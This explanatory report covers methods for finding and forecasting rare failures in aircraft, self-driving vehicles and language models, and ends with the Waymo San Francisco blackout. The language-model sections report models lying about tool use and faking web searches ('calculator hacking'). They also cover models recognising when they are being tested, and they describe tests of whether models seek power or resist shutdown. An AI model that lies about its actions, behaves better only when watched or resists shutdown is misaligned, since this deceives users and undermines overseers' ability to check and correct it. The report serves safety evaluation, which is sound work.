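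The developers already knew the cause of some of the three-aircraft failures. Each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three then got the same instruction to climb, which left them no further apart vertically. In some of the other, less realistic failures, a pilot suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft. This is even rarer in real life than in the simulation, because ACAS X gives pilots an early traffic alert that the simulator left out.

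The same kind of search can compare two versions of a system by rewarding cases where only one of them fails. Starting from 2,700 encounters, it found 28 paths on which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and 39 on which only TCAS failed. ACAS X also did better in large plain simulations, with 17% to 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS. The 28 paths give engineers concrete cases that the new system handles worse than the old one, though the ratio of 28 to 39 is not a comparison of failure rates.

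### What the searches found in a commercial truck

Researchers had mostly tried such searches on simple driving programs. In July 2026, Warner, Eddy and colleagues reported in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* that they had applied two of them to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. The planner is the software that decides how the truck should move. The team came from Stanford University and Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company that also supported the work.

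The two methods were adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling, which comes from *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024). A diffusion model is a neural network that gradually turns random noise into new examples resembling its training data. The tester runs a batch of random disturbances, keeps those that brought the vehicles closest together and trains the model on them. The model then generates a new batch, and the tester again keeps the worst. The aim is to produce varied failures in roughly the proportions in which they occur in operation. On five test problems with up to 1,200 dimensions, the samples matched the true mix of failures more closely than those from the other methods tried.

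In the truck study, another vehicle cut into the truck's lane on a highway. At each moment, the test added an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors followed a normal distribution that widened with distance, with a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road when the vehicle was 50 metres ahead. Before evaluation, each search had 1,000 training runs, which took about 9 hours for adaptive stress testing and 13 for diffusion.

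| Method | Runs | Time | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 26 h 14 min | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 5 h 32 min | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3 h 53 min | 3.1% | $0.518 |

At the study's price of $1.20 an hour, the plain simulations cost about $31 and produced no failures. Training cost another $11 or so for adaptive stress testing and $16 for diffusion. By comparison, a simple standard driving model crashed in 40.1% of plain simulations, so the commercial planner was a much harder test for the search methods.

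Only the plain runs give evidence about the truck's failure rate, which is neither 94.6% nor 3.1%. Applying the rule of three to those runs gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15%, or about one collision in 670 such manoeuvres with the assumed sensor errors.

Adaptive stress testing found many more collisions, but they required much less likely errors. The average log-probability of its runs was −2,870, compared with −1,491 for diffusion. Runs of different lengths aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is enormous on a logarithmic scale. Warner and colleagues found that the diffusion failures were about as likely as ordinary runs, and that adaptive stress testing tended to settle on one pattern. A collision required the other vehicle to appear further left than it was, but the program often needlessly made it appear too far right first.

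The result also depended heavily on the search settings. In preliminary tests, changing only the learning rate, which controls how strongly the program adjusts after each batch, moved the share of collisions from 3% to 96%. A search may find few failures because its settings are poor, so a low count is not evidence that a truck is safe.

Nine of the 300 diffusion runs ended in a collision, and ten more came within 1.5 seconds of one. The team classed four of the collisions as unavoidable because avoiding them would have required harder braking than the truck could do, and attributed the other five to the planner. This test may miss some of the planner's failures, since reacting late also increases the braking required.

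To help engineers understand the failures, the team analysed 300 of them from adaptive stress testing using principal component analysis, which looks for a few basic patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. Each failure was a list of position errors over time. Grouping the results gave three typical patterns, which the team calls "eigenfailures". Replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario tested, so engineers could use them to check a repair without repeating all 300 runs. The largest errors tended to come just before the collision, which indicates where in the manoeuvre the planner is most sensitive.

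The three patterns are less useful as a list of the truck's weaknesses because they come from the method that tended to repeat itself. The first three components also explained only 40% of the variation in errors along the road. The analysis did not include the nine diffusion collisions, which were more realistic.

### How far can one trust the simulator?

All these methods depend on the simulator and on P₀. In the drone example, 540 runs give the failure rate to within 10%, but that margin covers only sampling error. More runs would reduce it without correcting errors in the wind model. If the standard deviation of real winds is 10% larger than in the model, the wind that crashes the drone is only 4.3 standard deviations from the average, and the true failure rate is nearly eight times the estimate. If it is 20% larger, the true rate is about 37 times the estimate.

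Errors of this size are hard to rule out because rare failures tend to involve extreme conditions, for which engineers have the least data. Sinha and colleagues assume in the neural bridge sampling paper that P₀ is known, and they warn that a gap between the model and reality could lead to overconfidence. A wrong P₀ does less harm when the aim is to find failures because, as O'Kelly and colleagues argue, a search can turn up dangerous scenarios even if the model's estimate of how often they occur is wrong.

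For the truck, Warner and colleagues treated the sensor errors in their model as an upper limit instead of fitting P₀ to a real sensor. They argued that a truck whose sensor meets this specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This argument works better for the size of the errors than for their pattern. The model draws a separate error at each moment, whereas a real sensor might misplace a vehicle in the same direction for several seconds. Such an error could be small at every moment and still be extremely unlikely under the model. They also did not examine how well the simulated collisions carry over to real roads.

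One remedy is to fit the model to logs. O'Kelly and colleagues did this for the simulated drivers, but their recordings contained only human traffic and could not show how people behave around a driverless car. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, by Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at Waymo (2024), used 44,911 recorded stretches of driving as the operational distribution itself. For each recording, software simulated 32 ways the scene might continue after the first second. A statistical model then used a small number of evaluated recordings to predict which others were likely to contain near-accidents, and the method next evaluated those with the most uncertain predictions. It found 10 times as many problems as plain sampling, and its estimated rate had one-fifteenth of the variance.

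This makes the starting situations realistic, but a situation that occurs once in a million recordings has only about a 4% chance of appearing in 44,911 recordings. How each scene continues also depends on a model of how other road users behave.

Engineers can also check whether a simulated failure is realistic by looking in the logs for near misses that began the same way, reproducing the failure on a test track or asking people who know the system. In the ACAS X tests, such checks confirmed the problem with conflicting messages and cast doubt on the sudden manoeuvres. But they cover only failures that the simulator can produce. To look for missing ones, engineers can compare simulated and real rates for events that are common enough to appear in logs, such as hard braking. A mismatch shows that the model is wrong, but a match for events that occur once in a thousand trips gives much less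 assurance about crashes that occur once in a hundred million, because those may have quite different causes.

A simulator may leave out some causes of failure. The school bus failure in Austin, for example, followed a remote assistant's wrong answer. If a simulator models the car, the road and the traffic but not the assistant, that failure has zero probability in the simulation, and no choice of proposal, threshold or search will find it.

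## How are rare failures of language models found and forecast before release?

A driving simulator needs a model of traffic, and an error in that model can distort every failure rate the simulator produces. Developers of a chat service have an advantage because their logs already show what users typed and how often. They can replay these recorded conversations with a new language model to see how it responds. OpenAI calls its version of this method deployment simulation.

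### Letting a new model answer old conversations

In the procedure that Williams and colleagues describe, OpenAI draws user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic, keeps each conversation up to the chosen message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list. OpenAI adds any it finds, sets a fixed grading prompt for each kind, and uses the share of failing replies as its forecast of the rate after release. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the two rates.

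The graders have to stay the same between the forecast and the check, because otherwise an apparent change in the model might only be a change in the grading. But an unchanged grader can still be inaccurate. If it misses half of all failures, it will probably miss about half both times, and the forecast will still look accurate.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. Like silent running, it can't show how users would have reacted to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

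The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of failure, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tool use. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 came from about 200,000 conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and were checked against about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4.

These sample sizes are consistent with OpenAI's stated detection limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one failure on average, and about 37% of such samples contain none.

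Finding a new kind of failure takes more cases than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit detects any new kind that appears at least ten times. If a failure occurs once in 35,000 conversations, a sample of 700,000 contains 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5%. If there are up to ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of failure, so any that existed were probably rarer than 1 in 35,000, provided the audit does detect every kind that appears at least ten times.

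### How good were the forecasts?

When a failure's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons (92%) and OpenAI's Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremism. No model had ever produced extremist content in response to that set, so it predicted no change each time, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. In the other ten comparisons the gap is smaller, with simulation right in nine and Challenging Prompts in seven. It is still fair to count the extremism misses, because a test that always gives zero is no use for forecasting.

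Nobody knows before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more. When smaller changes are included, simulation gave the right answer in 20 of 27 comparisons and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The forecasts of actual rates varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI reports that the median error across all the releases was a factor of 1.5. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

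| Kind of failure | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

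The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. Lying about tools became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. But for disallowed content, such as hate and extremism, the forecast was too low in eight of eleven categories. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

A forecast should also beat the simplest alternative, which is to assume that every failure stays as common as it was in the last release. Overall, deployment simulation did not. The team scored each forecast p by

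−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where K is the number of failures among N real replies. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. Simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but slightly worse on average. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer in 8 of 11 categories. Where the rate changed less, it was closer in only 3 of 9.

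The average depends heavily on common failures, so we can learn little from it about rare ones. Simulation would have come out ahead without its poor forecast for made-up facts, the most common of the twenty failures, though that isn't a good reason to drop the category. The forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5 but hardly affected the average.

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The advantage over Challenging Prompts was not statistically significant with the original forecasts (p = 0.13), but it was with the revised ones (p = 0.006). The team later corrected an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was, which left p at 0.047. They say this last result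 should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the data.

### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

Calculator hacking, the pretended web search described earlier, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model and found that the audit would have revealed the problem before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the failure was relatively common.

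For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 in 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given 11.0, which is too low by a factor of only about three. A developer who relied on the simulation would have expected the rate to fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but it roughly tripled.

Such an error can arise because users have different conversations with the new model or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer real conversations between users and GPT-5.4. Any remaining gap between simulated and real rates must then come mainly from the environment. The environment accounted for most of the error in the worst forecasts, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of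 about 2.5.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service. They say they have since fixed it, but a later release has to show that the fix worked. The case also shows why a developer should simulate the current model before the new one. If the simulation gets the current model's known rates wrong, its forecasts for the new model deserve little trust.

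Changes in what users ask are harder to fix. Failure rates for one model often varied more from week to week than between releases, although updates to OpenAI's hidden instructions may explain part of this. The team sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones would probably have been better.

### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by giving whole conversations to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from real use or a test. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of conventional test cases as tests. OpenAI reports that the figure was 5.4% for real traffic and 5.1% for simulated traffic.

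They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being overseen. These signs appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of cases in two groups of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Explicit remarks about being tested for good behaviour appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of those test cases. On all three measures, the rates in simulated and real traffic were within a factor of 2.6 of each other.

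Part of the difference comes from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py", so more natural test prompts might do better. In this experiment, GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations. Before a real release, the new model has to continue from another model's replies, and the experiment doesn't rule out that the new model might detect the change in style.

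### Simulating tools

Replay is harder when a model can use tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the recording. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would solve this, but the model could leak data or delete files, which are harms the test is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the result of each tool call. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulated results were unconvincing when the second model had no further help. When another model had to choose which of two versions of a task was real, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

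The team then gave the tool simulator the original recording, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. If a command needed only the code, the simulator could run it in the copy and return the true output. It could also use the recording to reproduce connection failures and other faults. When the simulator had these resources, the judging model picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give.

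The judge and the tool simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed unrealistic details that a different judge would notice. The failure rates are better evidence. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own recorded tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were just about within the error bars of the real ones. In the same set-up, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The recorded tasks all came from cases where the full state of the code was available, and the results may be worse where it isn't.

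### The traffic that nobody replays

The ChatGPT forecasts leave out a good deal of use. The sample contains only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, OpenAI employees, Codex, and all use through the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models.

Some of these gaps probably matter. People may choose a temporary chat for a sensitive subject, and companies that build on the API write their own instructions for the model, which can trigger failures that ordinary ChatGPT use does not. OpenAI applied the same exclusions when it measured the real rates after release, so a good match between forecast and result is not evidence that the forecast holds for the excluded traffic.

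When a service has no suitable logs, for example because the product is new, engineers can simulate the users as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on synthetic customers, who react to each reply over several turns, with simulated tools in place of the bank's systems. Across four versions of an agent that handled card deliveries, the scores from simulated conversations correlated strongly with those from real ones. The method is useful for common failures, but a test of this size can miss rare ones. The comparison used 250 simulated conversations per version, and by the rule of three, 250 conversations without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.2%.

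### A public substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the anonymised transcripts. Williams's team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

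Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the higher rate of a given failure, a little better than chance. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

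*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five OpenAI models, found that WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. This is a good sign, since the recorded conversations were years older than the failure. A failure must occur in about 1 in 33,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. The forecasts were much less accurate than the average error suggests, with 95% of them falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

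WildChat is a poor guide to failures that involve tools or long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most connected with such tasks. The direction of this result is plausible, but the figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour in general, because those six kinds make up most of that group. The two figures probably come from different kinds of average.

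Public data also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply showed any misalignment. For the 11 models that also appear in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit for serious misbehaviour, the two rankings were almost identical. This may mean that WildChat measures something important or, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge, that Petri's overall scores depend largely on ordinary faults. The agreement is no evidence about failures that occur once in a million replies, because a sample of 10,000 is too small to rank models by them. An OpenAI model was also judging OpenAI's competitors, although replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the order.

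### Forecasting beyond the sample

Deployment simulation records one reply per conversation, and that reply either fails or doesn't. A query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a failure, is more informative. It distinguishes a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a billion, while a single reply would almost certainly look safe in both cases. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast failures in a much larger set of queries than they test.

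Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. A tester with 1,000 queries can estimate Q(100) and, more roughly, Q(1,000), but wants to know Q(100,000). Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability r into a score

s = −ln(−ln r),

which rises with r. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls along a straight line once the score is high enough:

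ln(1/n) = a·s + b, so s = −(ln n + b)/a,

where a is negative. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Converted back into probabilities, the line becomes

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(1/a), with C = e^(b/a).

Each time n grows tenfold, the logarithm of Q(n) shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and the highest value is 10⁻⁴. For simplicity, this example draws the line through these two points instead of ten. Between one query in 100 and one in 1,000, the size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies it by two-thirds. At one query in 10,000, it should be 2.67, which gives a probability of about 0.002. At one in 100,000, it should be 1.78, which gives about 0.017. The highest probability in the test was 1 in 10,000, but the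 tester should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to elicit the failure about once in 60 attempts.

The other queries add to the risk. If users send each of 100,000 queries once, summing the elicitation probabilities along the whole line gives about 0.13 expected failures, or about a 12% chance of at least one. That is around seven times the risk from the worst query alone.

The forecast is sensitive to the few highest values. A new set of 1,000 queries could easily have a highest value three times larger or smaller, and the table shows how this would change the forecast.

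| Share of queries | Highest tested value 0.00003 | Highest tested value 0.0001 | Highest tested value 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.064 |
| Worst 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.065 | 0.20 |

A tenfold range in the measurement becomes about a 22-fold range in the forecast for 100,000 queries. Using ten points makes the line steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which queries are in the test.

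### How large were the errors?

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then calculated the probability that various Claude models would answer with one particular harmful sentence. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could calculate even tiny probabilities without sampling any answers. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from much larger sets. Their method fits a line to the highest scores, and they compared it with a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

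The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The middle row uses the probability of a key word instead of the whole sentence.

| What they forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
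| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so most of the average must come from a minority that were wrong by more than a factor of 1,000. When the test had 900 queries and the larger set 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so its errors were usually on the cautious side.

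One exact sentence is only one of many ways a model can word the same dangerous instructions. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. The average error for the highest elicitation probability was only 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the larger set would contain nothing worse than the test gave an error of 0.47. The probabilities in this experiment were higher, since 100 answers are too few to detect a chance of one in a million, and this probably made them easier to forecast.

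Jones and colleagues also tested whether a developer's instructions to a model could lead it to seek power or resist being shut down. They generated about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as medicine and sales, and gave each assistant multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer. Their forecasts of the highest probability of that answer were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.14 in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, which are those where no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

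### What if the tail changes shape?

The forecasts depend on the line staying straight beyond the tested range. In the example with 1,000 queries, suppose that one query in 50,000 is in a dialect in which the model never learned to refuse, and that these queries succeed half the time. The test has only about a 2% chance of including one, so the tester will very probably draw the same line as before and forecast 0.017 for the worst query in 100,000. The true value is 0.5, about 30 times higher, and nothing in the test data would reveal the mistake.

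The forecast can also be too high. If a safety filter blocks every query above a certain level of risk, the line will keep rising beyond the highest real values.

The experiments give some support to the assumption. In the tests with sampled answers, many of the plots, though not all, were close to straight at the upper end. But each set of queries came from one model following one set of instructions, so the queries had much in common. Real users write in many languages and for many purposes, so their queries are more likely to include a small, hidden group with its own behaviour.

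The larger sets were also at most about a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since that takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. This is optimistic, because a billion real queries are a million times as many as a test of 1,000 and could include many more unusual groups, and nobody can check the forecast before release.

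They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Attackers break this assumption whenever they adapt to what has worked before. A developer can make the test more realistic by using recorded conversations, and Williams and colleagues suggest extending deployment simulation by oversampling conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimate with sampling weights. Even then, a failure that depends on a new ability of the model may never arise in conversations recorded with an older model.

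### Estimating a tiny probability directly

Another group of methods estimates very small probabilities without extrapolating. Wu and Hilton set out a simple version of the problem in 2025, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes and builds on it. Researchers choose a distribution over input texts and a target token, which is a word or part of a word, then estimate how often a random input makes that token the model's top prediction for the next token. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, the true probabilities lie between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and the models are tiny, with one to four layers.

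Some of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce a target. For the rarest targets, the search often finds no such input, so the estimate is zero.

Their other approach works with activations, the numbers the network computes internally before it chooses a token. It splits each activation into a part that favours the target and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. A thousand real activations give a million artificial ones, which is enough to estimate the chance of much rarer events. But the method treats the two parts as independent, and in real models they often aren't. Parulekar and Liu find that this tends to make the estimates too high for rare events.

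Their own method applies splitting, the step-by-step approach used for driving simulators, to activations. It avoids the independence assumption but needs a fitted model of which activations are normal, and errors in that model carry over to the estimate.

Which method is best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p of a true probability q with the Itakura–Saito loss,

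q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

On this measure, an estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stay finite at zero and let the user choose how much extra to penalise underestimates. With roughly equal penalties for underestimates and overestimates, splitting beat the recombination method on two of three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates were penalised much more, recombination could win because it tended to overestimate. That tendency may be quite acceptable when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

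These results all concern a single next token. A harmful answer is usually many tokens long and can take many forms, so the results are still far from an estimate of how often a chat model helps someone build a weapon.

### RareTrap and the question of whose prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that scores whole responses and needs no access to the model's internals, so it could measure commercial models through their APIs.

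RareTrap starts with a precisely defined distribution of prompts. To generate a prompt, it draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed formula converts them into 40 points in the space where a second, openly available model, the surrogate, represents tokens. The token nearest to each point goes into the prompt. The formula doesn't require neighbouring tokens to make sense together, so the prompts may not resemble anything a person would write.

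The method then uses splitting to reach the worst responses. Eshra and colleagues studied two costly failures: responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that repeat themselves almost entirely. RareTrap starts with 200 prompts. If at least 20 of them cause the failure, it reports their share and stops. Otherwise it increases the number of prompts to 1,000, keeps the 100 with the longest or most repetitive responses, and makes small changes to the random numbers used to generate those responses.

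With prompts from the surrogate Qwen3-0.6B, the chance of an overlong response among ten open-weight models ranged from 0.13% for Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The chance was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. In nearly all those cases, the model used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no text. The chance was 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high setting. That estimate took 3,700 prompts, with which plain sampling would have found only about one case. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude, so the estimate reflects the filter as well as the model.

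In four settings where plain sampling was practical, the average estimate from five RareTrap runs agreed with the plain-sampling estimate. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those checks covered. They also warn that ties, such as many responses of exactly the same length, can bias the estimates.

The results depended heavily on the surrogate. Nemotron-Nano-9B gave overlong responses to 54.5% of the prompts built with its own token space and to 0.9% of those built with Qwen3-0.6B's. Each surrogate defines a different population of prompts, so Eshra and colleagues treat each figure as correct for its own population rather than as measurement error. They therefore call their results controlled reference measures, not estimates of deployment prevalence. Using one surrogate for every model still allows a fair comparison on the same prompts, though the ranking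 may not hold for real users.

The same caution applies to the other methods, since each probability refers to a particular source of randomness.

| Source | What varies at random | What the probability describes |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Recent ChatGPT conversations and the new reply | Failures in the included part of ChatGPT traffic |
| Sheahan and Carroll | WildChat conversations and the new reply | Failures in public chats from 2023 and 2024 |
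| Jones and colleagues | Queries written by a language model | Failures in a larger set from the same source |
| Wu and Hilton | Texts from a chosen input distribution | One token being the model's first choice |
| Dorman and colleagues | The model's random choice of words | Rare outputs for one fixed prompt |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts built from random numbers | Extreme responses to those prompts |

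Turning RareTrap's figures into a rate for real use is possible in principle with sampling weights, but these depend on the probability that a user will type a given string of 40 tokens. Nobody knows that probability, and for most of RareTrap's strings it must be practically zero. The generator would also almost never produce the questions that people do ask, so hardly any sample would contain the prompts that matter most for the real rate.

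## Can the people on duty cope when a rare event arrives?

A company that can forecast a rare event still needs people who can deal with it. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars with a cautious rule for dark signals, and remote assistants could help in unclear situations. That evening the assistants fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions, buses and an ambulance.

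### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first account, explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant before going. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the confirmation requests spiked and created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

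At a regulator's conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled and called the figures trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave some of the figures in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume, and replies slowed. Cars stood at junctions until they received a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

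Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. The often repeated claim that 1,500 robotaxis stalled is wrong because it confuses the number of stops with the number of cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

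More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to fetch the car in the rest. A car that blocked a junction for half an hour before driving off would still count towards the 96%, and Waymo did not publish how long the stops lasted.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, gives the city's account. The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. A car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed it by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine heading for a burning building, and a third was in the way at the substation fire.

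Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Most reports of blocked streets came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because suspending the service didn't remove cars that were already stuck.

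The number of assistants working that night is not public. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, but that figure is for 17 February 2026. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, and they serve all of Waymo's cities. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the company told a city hearing in March that the system had simply been overwhelmed. It also reports that cars lost contact when the mobile network failed. Waymo mentioned only the volume of requests in its explanation to the regulator, so it is unclear how much lost connections contributed.

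Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and its staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that a Waymo manager told the hearing cars in a marked region don't need to send these requests at all. The company also told the hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and set up a triage system, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

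Waymo and the city still disagree about what should follow. Waymo took responsibility for the poor communication but told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. The city wants mandatory emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises and data on every long stop. It says its concern is a larger fleet in a larger emergency, such as an earthquake. Waymo is right that the raw number of stops overstates the cars' effect on traffic, but working out by how much would require the times and places of the stops, which Waymo holds.

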